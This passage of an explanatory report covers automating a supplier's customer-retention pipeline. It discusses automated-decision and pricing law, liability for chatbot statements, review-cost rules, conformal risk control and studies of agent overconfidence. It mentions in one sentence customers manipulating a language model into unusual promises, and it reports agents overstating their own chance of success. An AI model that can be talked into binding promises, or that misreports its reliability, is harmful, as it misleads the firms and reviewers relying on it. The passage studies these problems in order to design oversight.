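Closing an account is the clearest of the three cases, because it ends the customer's rights under a contract. A firm trying to retain customers has no reason to close their accounts, but it could use the retention pipeline's data to drop unprofitable customers. If software alone made that choice, the firm would need one of the three exceptions.

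### What a firm has to explain

People affected by these decisions can also ask for an explanation of how the software reached them. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The dispute was about the explanation, so the case doesn't establish that every refusal of a small contract is significant.

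In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be clear enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over a complex formula doesn't meet that standard. A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

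The court suggested that a firm could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. CARRE, the prototype described earlier, produces this kind of information when it recalculates a churn score from an edited record. Its written justifications would be much less suitable, because they don't reliably reflect how the system made its choice.

### The UK and California

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A significant decision is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect, so the three outputs would probably be classified the same way as in the EU.

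The main change is that a firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions. Instead, it must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive.

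The relaxation doesn't extend to special category data, such as health information (Lewis Silkin, *UK data reform becomes reality*, 2026). Such data can enter a pipeline by accident. If the accountant writes that an illness has delayed a payment, and a language model includes the illness in a summary used for the credit decision, the stricter rules could apply. The supplier could avoid this by removing such details before the decision.

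The definition of "meaningful" human involvement is still unsettled. Under the Act, firms must consider how far profiling led to the decision, and the government may specify cases that do or don't qualify. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator began consulting on new guidance.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to decisions on listed subjects instead of using a general test of significance. The subjects are financial services, housing, school admissions, employment and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *CPPA adopts ADMT, cybersecurity and risk assessment regulations*. Firms that already use ADMT for such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the state privacy agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Their duties include notifying people and giving them a choice about the use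 of ADMT.

A decision is exempt from California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses that output along with other information, and has the authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. An employee who sees only a proposed refusal and an "approve" button would not qualify.

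| Output | EU | UK | California, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention discount | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Refusal of credit terms | Probably needs an exception | Probably allowed with safeguards | Covered if it counts as a financial service |
| Closed account | Needs an exception | Allowed with safeguards | Not covered for a coffee machine |

### Churn scores and credit scores under the EU AI Act

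Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. Churn scoring isn't on the list, and neither is credit scoring of companies.

A churn model could still become high-risk if the firm used it for something else. The coffee supplier's model already includes late payments, so a manager might use its scores to choose which self-employed customers can pay by invoice. The firm would then be using the scores to assess creditworthiness. Under the Act, a firm that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the duties of its provider, even if it bought the system from a vendor.

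Under the EU AI Act, people must be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve each credit decision. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 in an amendment made in July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply in the meantime.

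The Act's transparency duties did start on 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. People who deal directly with an AI system must be told that it is AI, unless this is obvious. This duty matters for the coffee supplier even when its customer is a company, because the office manager who negotiates with the supplier's AI agent is a person.

### Prices set with personal data

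New York has required a disclosure for some personalised prices since 10 November 2025. If an algorithm uses a consumer's personal data to set a price, the seller must display this sentence next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The statute (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*) covers purchases for personal, family or household use, so it does not cover the supplier's office machines.

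Even if the supplier rented machines to households, many of its retention discounts would be exempt, because the rule doesn't apply when an existing subscriber gets a price below the one in their contract for the same product. Lowering the rent on a customer's current machine from $180 to $162 would be exempt. Offering a newer machine at $162 might not be, because it is arguably a different product. A seller that ignores a warning from the state's attorney general risks a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

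The One Fair Price Act, a bill in the New York State Senate (*An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025), would replace the disclosure with a ban and remove the exemption for subscribers. A seller could still base a discount on a customer's purchase history, but could not combine that history with most other types of personal data to do so. Sellers would also have to disclose the discount's conditions and give it to everyone who met them.

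This would be a serious problem for a consumer churn pipeline. A churn score that combines orders with complaints and service visits uses more than purchase history, so a discount based on it would probably be illegal. A holdout group could also be a problem, because the firm withholds the discount from customers who qualify for it. Offering everyone the same publicly available discount would remain legal.

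The legislature passed the bill on 4 June 2026, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature on 24 November, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). New York City's council passed a similar ban on 12 November, and the mayor had indicated that he would sign it. The ban would take effect a year after becoming law. The city's version would also let consumers ask which personal data a seller considered in setting their price, and how.

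Other states treat retention offers more leniently. From 1 July 2027, Connecticut will generally ban retailers from using personal data to set prices, and Maryland has restricted the practice at large food retailers and food delivery services since 1 October 2026. Both exempt certain offers meant to keep customers, according to the National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. A firm that sells to consumers in several states therefore needs to record where each customer is and which data affected the price.

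### Pricing tools that competitors share

Since 1 January 2026, California's antitrust law has banned using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitor data to influence prices. The law also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting a tool's recommended price but doesn't define coercion, according to the National Law Review.

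These rules can apply to sales between businesses, so they matter more to the coffee supplier than New York's disclosure requirement does. A vendor's tool that several coffee suppliers use, and that takes their prices into account, could be a common pricing algorithm, but a program the supplier wrote for itself that uses only the supplier's own costs would not be.

The federal Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, whether people or software carry them out. In Gibson v. Cendyn (2025), a federal appeals court held that competing hotels' licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade. The law is even harder to apply to separate agents that keep prices high without any agreement, as in the experiments described earlier.

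State limits may also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a New York law that barred landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. The judge ruled that the recommendations were commercial speech and that the software vendor would probably win, but called the decision a "close call". Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) argues that the reasoning could apply to laws on personalised pricing, including the One Fair Price Act.

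### Who is bound when software makes the deal

If the pipeline makes an offer and the customer accepts, the supplier will usually be bound even if no employee saw the offer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody reviewed the program's actions or the terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

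Under the Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program, such as ordering 10 machines instead of one, can cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct the error and they promptly report it and return what they received. A firm whose program makes a mistake has no equivalent right and must rely on ordinary contract law.

Under ordinary contract law, a business can usually get out of a contract more easily when its mistake was obvious than when it was plausible. If the coffee supplier's pipeline offered a $180 machine for $12 a month, the supplier could argue that the customer must have known something was wrong. It would struggle to make that argument about the outdated price table, which produced a monthly charge of $154.80 instead of $162. If all 600 customers accepted that price for a year, honouring it would cost the supplier $51,840.

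A firm can also be liable for wrong information that isn't part of the contract. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

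The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have trusted one part of the website more than another. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information, not a contract made by software. Courts haven't settled how far a firm is bound when a customer manipulates its language model into making an unusual promise. The firm can reduce the risk by stating in its terms that only a written order confirmation changes the price, and by having ordinary code fill in the price on that confirmation.

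## Deciding which steps run without review

The coffee supplier can decide whether to review a kind of case by comparing what a review costs with what it saves on average. A review prevents a loss only if the case is wrong and the reviewer notices, so the rule is:

review if error probability × loss per error × catch rate > cost of review

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $4 in staff time.

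| | Discount | Machine order | Machine order, weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss per error | $100 | $400 | $400 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Average saving per review | $0.60 | $4.80 | $3.20 |
| Saving minus the $4 cost | −$3.40 | +$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Review? | No | Yes | No |

Errors in discounts cost only $1 per case on average, so reviewing them would lose money even if the reviewer caught every one. Reviewing machine orders is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least half of the errors. Catch rates varied widely in the experiments described earlier, so the supplier should measure its own reviewer's rate before relying on this result.

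False alarms can also make review lose money. If reviewers wrongly stop 5 percent of correct orders, and each wrongly stopped order costs $20 in delay and extra work, false alarms cost about $0.98 per order. This is more than the $0.80 per order gained by reviewing machine orders when reviewers catch 60 percent of errors.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proposes a similar rule, under which a language model should hand a decision to a person if its probability of being right is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). For the supplier's machine orders, that threshold is 99 percent. The rule assumes that the person is always right. A less reliable reviewer should see fewer cases, because the threshold falls to 98.3 percent if the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and to 97.5 percent if the reviewer catches 40 percent.

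If the law requires a person's involvement, the supplier has to provide it whatever the arithmetic says.

### What the rule misses

The rule applies to one case at a time, but a fault such as an outdated price table can spoil a whole run. Suppose each run has a 1-in-200 chance of a fault that costs $60,000, or $100 for each of its 600 cases. The average loss is $300 per run but only $0.50 per case, so a $4 review of each case isn't worthwhile. A $50 check of the run's totals that catches 90 percent of such faults prevents an average loss of $270 per run, so it is worth making. It would still save more than it costs if the fault were one-fifth as likely.

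A manager might be tempted to drop this check because there would be no fault to find in about three years out of four.

The rule also depends on whether the supplier can undo an error. If it waits a day before shipping, customers might notice half of the wrong orders in time to cancel them. If each cancellation costs $10, the average loss per error falls from $400 to $205. A review then saves only $2.46, so a one-day delay can replace the review.

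The supplier needs a hard limit that makes an action impossible if it could cause a loss that the supplier couldn't survive or a customer couldn't recover from, even if the expected loss is small. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaved safely 99 percent of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1 percent could still score well on average.

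The supplier's 2 percent error rate is only an estimate. If it comes from six errors in 300 test orders, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 percent, and each review would save between about $1.70 and $10.30. Reviewing unnecessarily would waste up to $2.30 per order, while wrongly dropping review could cost up to $6.30. The supplier should therefore keep reviewing for now, which also gives it more data on the error rate.

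If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, reviewing machine orders is not worthwhile when fewer than about 1.7 percent are wrong. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below this, the supplier needs about 180 independent orders in a row without an error. If the true rate is 2 percent, the chance of such a run is less than 3 percent, so the supplier would probably have to improve the order step first.

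### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Error rates can vary widely between cases, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the supplier creates 150 machine orders a week. The chance of an error is 9.5 percent for the 25 orders from customers with duplicate accounts or unusual addresses and 0.5 percent for the other 125, so the average is still 2 percent. If review catches 60 percent of errors, reviewing all 150 orders gains $120 a week after costs, while reviewing only the 25 doubtful ones gains $470.

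Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. The system scores how likely its prediction is to be right in each case and handles only the cases that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold automates more cases but usually lets more errors through.

Even a perfect score can't avoid some reviews if the pipeline makes more errors than the supplier will accept. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

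share of cases to review ≥ (error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

In the earlier example, 52 of 600 cases (8.7 percent) were wrong. To get the error rate among unreviewed cases down to 2 percent, the supplier has to review at least 41 cases a week, or 6.8 percent. That would be enough only if all 41 were wrong, and any real score would also select some correct cases for review, so the supplier would have to review more.

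A case that breaks a clear rule doesn't need a reviewer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes three outcomes for an agent's action: carry it out, ask a person, or refuse it. At the supplier, the hard limits already block some actions, which leaves the reviewer more time for unclear cases.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold so that errors stay within a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for machine-learning models in general. To use it, the supplier needs a calibration set, a sample of past cases that have known outcomes and were not used to build the scoring model.

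Suppose each case has a risk score and the pipeline automates every case that scores below the threshold. For a target α, the supplier picks the highest threshold that satisfies this condition:

(wrong cases below the threshold + 1) ÷ (number of calibration cases + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1 percent, the threshold can let through up to nine wrong cases, because (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) is 0.01. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, the result would exceed 1 percent even with zero errors, so every case would go to review.

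The guarantee is that the probability of the next case being both automated and wrong is at most α. It holds under these conditions:

- The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.
- The loss from a case has a known maximum, which is 1 if the supplier simply counts errors.
- Making the threshold more cautious never increases the loss from any case.
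- Some setting, such as reviewing everything, keeps the loss from every case within the target.

There is also a technical continuity condition, which the rule above satisfies.

The guarantee limits errors as a share of all cases, not just automated ones. In the example, the nine errors would be 1.5 percent of the automated cases if the threshold automated 600 of the 999 cases, and 3 percent if it automated only 300.

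In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) use the method to decide when an agent that operates phone apps can act without asking the user. With a 1 percent target, their formula limits harmful autonomous actions to 1 percent of all proposed actions, although they write that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". If the agent carried out half of its proposals without asking, up to 2 percent of those actions could be harmful.

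The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the supplier might have drawn, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The true error rate of the chosen threshold depends on which set was drawn. In the example with 999 cases, that rate has about a 46 percent chance of being above 1 percent and about a 7 percent chance of being above 1.5 percent. A firm that needs more certainty can use a stricter method that gives, for example, 95 percent confidence that the chosen threshold meets the target.

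### When the guarantee fails

Changes in the business break the first condition. If the supplier calibrates in spring and launches a new machine in autumn, the autumn cases are no longer exchangeable with the spring ones. Kotte tested this with language models that extract information and answer questions, calibrating the threshold on one dataset and using it on another whose error rate was above the target. With the transferred threshold, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not fix these failures, but it did help when conditions changed gradually. It also requires prompt feedback on which cases were wrong, and the supplier may wait months for feedback on offers.

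Cases that succeed or fail together cause a different problem. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the work of judging agents' runs a language model could take over from people. On one set of web tasks that agents had attempted repeatedly, a standard method approved automating 98 percent of the judgements with an error limit of 20 percent. The error rate was supposed to exceed that limit at most 5 percent of the time, but it did so 17.5 percent of the time when Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks at random. The method didn't fail in three simulations designed to break it, so the evidence comes mainly from this dataset.

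In the same study, 520 runs on 13 programming-terminal tasks gave only about as much information as 30 independent runs. For errors in the shared price table, the supplier's 600 cases in a run count as one case.

Gan and colleagues propose redrawing whole tasks when setting the threshold. With an error limit of 10 percent, this let a small model they had trained handle 30 percent of judgements on tool-use tasks and 59 percent on web tasks. However, the model rejected all of these runs as failures, and certifying successes was much harder. A similar model could help the supplier stop bad orders automatically, but it would not justify approving orders without review.

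The third condition can fail if the supplier measures the loss after review, because reviewers can introduce errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Later work drops the condition and gives weaker guarantees. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the guarantee depends on the chosen threshold changing little when one case is added or removed. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the loss can exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the number of calibration cases grows.

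The supplier can avoid this problem by counting only errors in automated cases and measuring the reviewer's errors separately.

### Can a model say which cases to review?

The guarantee holds for any risk score, but a poor score leaves few cases below the threshold. The easiest score to get is the model's own stated confidence, but tests suggest that the model is often no less confident about the cases it gets wrong.

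In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Correct solution rated higher than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% of pairs |
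| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% of pairs |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% of pairs |

The last column, where guessing would score 50 percent, matters most for choosing which cases to review. Recalibration almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence, but it can't improve the ranking of cases.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs instead of checking whether the solution was correct made it less overconfident. The ranking also improved for Gemini and Claude, to 57 and 64 percent of pairs, but with only 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence in right and wrong solutions about equally.

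Other tests found overconfidence at every stage of a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before starting work in a programming terminal, and their predictions were 13 to 41 percentage points too high. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77 percent confident on average but succeeded in only 31 percent of them. At the end, their average confidence was 65 percent, still far too high.

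Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence had become better at separating successes from failures on their 26 airline customer-service tasks, but not on general research tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' confidence can help rank cases, but that firms should recalibrate it before treating it as a probability.

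Each kind of case needs its own recalibration. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated overall, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent against an actual 78 percent. But its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some groups of comments.

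The same study shows why the model shouldn't decide whether to escalate a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models the likely accuracy of a prediction and let them choose whether to act on it or escalate. Qwen3.5-9B was equally likely to do either when the stated accuracy was about 56 percent; for GPT-5-nano, the figure was about 91 percent. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, and having it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 percent. Once the supplier has a reliable probability, one line of code can compare it with the threshold and make the correct choice every time.

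Training can improve the confidence signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched its eventual results. In text-based games, the model learned to predict early which tasks it would fail, but mostly not which attempts at the same task would fail. Results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive.

The supplier can also use code to check for duplicate accounts, repeated repairs and conflicting records, which are better evidence than the model's assessment. It could train a separate model on these facts and on reviewers' past corrections, much as T-Tech did with its operators' responses.

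### Replacing a model's decision with a fixed policy

Some decisions recur so often that a language model doesn't need to make them each time. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, work out the best choice for each recurring situation in advance and let ordinary code apply it. They call the result a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It takes four steps to build and run:

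1. Code reduces each past conversation to the few facts that matter for the next decision, which together form a state.
2. It counts how often each outcome follows each action, and assigns every action a cost.
3. A standard algorithm finds the action with the lowest expected total cost in each state.
4. In live use, code carries out that action whenever the state settles what to do. The language model handles everything else.

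In one example, a phone customer can't send picture messages. Asking about foreign travel takes one turn of conversation and reveals the fault in 75 percent of cases. Checking airplane mode and checking the network setting each reveal a fault in 50 percent of cases, but the airplane mode check takes one turn and the network check takes two. The policy is to check first for the fault with the highest probability per turn, so the order is travel, airplane mode, network.

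Vatsa and Eiers tested the method on simulated phone-support conversations.

| Agent | Tasks solved, out of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 33 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with the fixed policy | 109 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 110 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the fixed policy | 112 | 0.25 |

With Opus 5.5, the cost per conversation fell from $0.49 to about $0.01. The policy solved 90 of another 114 tasks without any language model.

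The gain came mostly from code that made Qwen finish its checks. Qwen alone mostly failed because it passed the customer to a human too early, and the code prevented that. The order of the checks mattered little. On those other tasks, Qwen completed 102 with the solved order and 97 with a random one. Putting the checklist in Qwen's prompt instead raised its score from 31 to only 69. This is another reason for the supplier to enforce a required step in code instead of relying on a prompt.

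Another test used a decision much like the supplier's choice between approving, rejecting and reviewing a case. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a failed software test may indicate a real fault or a temporary glitch. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of work, undoing a harmless change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. To minimize the expected time lost, the program should ignore the failure if the probability of a real fault is below 12.5 percent, undo the change if it is above 75 percent, and ask a person in between.

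The program did no better than the much simpler rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person. It cost $14.16 per failure and the rule cost $13.23, a difference that could be due to chance. Before calibration, the program was right in only 72 percent of the cases where it was most confident of a real fault, below the 75 percent needed to justify undoing a change. An error in a probability matters only if it moves a case across a threshold. At the supplier, for example, the review decision is the same whether 1 or 3 percent of discounts are wrong, because review wouldn't pay for itself until the rate reached 6.7 percent.

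The method is less useful where most of the work is writing. On a programming project, the policy could settle only 15 to 22 percent of the agent's turns. It also brought no gain on two retail benchmarks, where the agent already solved most tasks. Language models played the phone-support customers, and real customers may be less predictable.

The supplier could choose offers using a fixed policy, written as a table. If the choice depends on four facts with three possible values each, the table has 81 rows. A manager who spent five minutes on each row could approve the whole table in less than seven hours, while reviewing each week's 600 cases takes 50 hours. Any case that doesn't fit the table would go to a person. One wrong row would affect every customer who matches it, so the supplier should check the totals for each row and require approval for any change.

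### Whether every transaction needs a person

One argument for keeping a person involved in every transaction is that the firm remains responsible for the result. ABP Live's *Just Because AI Can Act Independently Doesn't Mean It Should*, an opinion piece by the head of an automation company, argues that an agent shouldn't be given authority to act just because it can make a decision. For example, an agent might notice that an invoice doesn't match a contract, but deciding whether to accept the difference may take commercial judgement. The article still favours letting agents handle routine transactions and pass exceptions to people.

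Rabanser and colleagues also argue that agents must meet a higher standard when they work unattended, because nobody checks their output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This argument is strong when the reviewer catches most errors, but much weaker if the reviewer approves nearly everything.

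The opposing view is that requiring approval for whole categories of action wastes people's attention. *SAFETY SENTRY* criticises systems that treat saving a temporary file the same way as deleting important data. If a person had to approve every credit at the supplier, a $5 correction would need the same approval as a $500 refund.

TechTarget's *AI agents need boring rules to do useful work* argues that agents shouldn't improvise with payments, approvals or inventory reservations, because a business needs the same answer under the same conditions. That is a reason to use ordinary code for these tasks, but not to have a person approve each one, because two reviewers may disagree about the same order and one reviewer may decide differently when busy.

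Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of human review. If the purpose is to catch errors, the supplier can measure whether review does so and apply the review-cost rule. If the purpose is accountability, a named manager can be responsible for a step's limits and audits without approving every case. But staff who read cases also notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as customers who find the offers insulting. The rule leaves out this benefit, which is a good reason to keep a random audit even where the rule doesn't justify reviewing every case. A firm that has never measured its error rate or the share of errors its reviewers catch can't use the rule to justify removing human review.

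### The five steps

The table applies these ideas to the supplier's pipeline, where each review costs $4 and catches 60 percent of errors. The last column gives the evidence the supplier needs before it stops reviewing individual cases. For discounts, where the break-even error rate is 6.7 percent, about 45 independent cases without an error are enough. Random audits and checks on whole runs continue at every step.

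| Step | Can a reviewer see an error? | Can the supplier undo it? | Hard limits | Form of review | Evidence needed before dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Rarely, because a wrong score looks plausible | Yes, until an offer goes out | Stop the run if blanks or zeros suddenly increase; cap the number of contacts | Approve each run from summary statistics | Scores match actual churn, and a holdout group shows that contacting customers pays |
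| Offer | Sometimes, with the full service history | Only before the customer receives it | Closed catalogue; one open retention offer per customer | Review exceptions, such as repeated repairs | Audited error rate below break-even for each kind of customer |
| Price | Single slips, but not a wrong price table | Partly, because a low price may be binding | Price floor, discount ceiling and a budget for each run | Approve each run from its totals | 45 audited discounts without an error, and the run check catches an old price table loaded on purpose |
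| Stock check | No, because stock can change after approval | Yes, by releasing the reservation | Reserve stock in the same transaction as the order | A person handles shortages only | No double orders in tests where two cases compete for the last machine |
| Order | Often, if the screen shows the system of record | Cheaply until the machine ships | One order per request key; a one-day delay before shipping | Review every order at first, then only doubtful ones | 180 audited orders without an error, and no duplicates in timeout tests |
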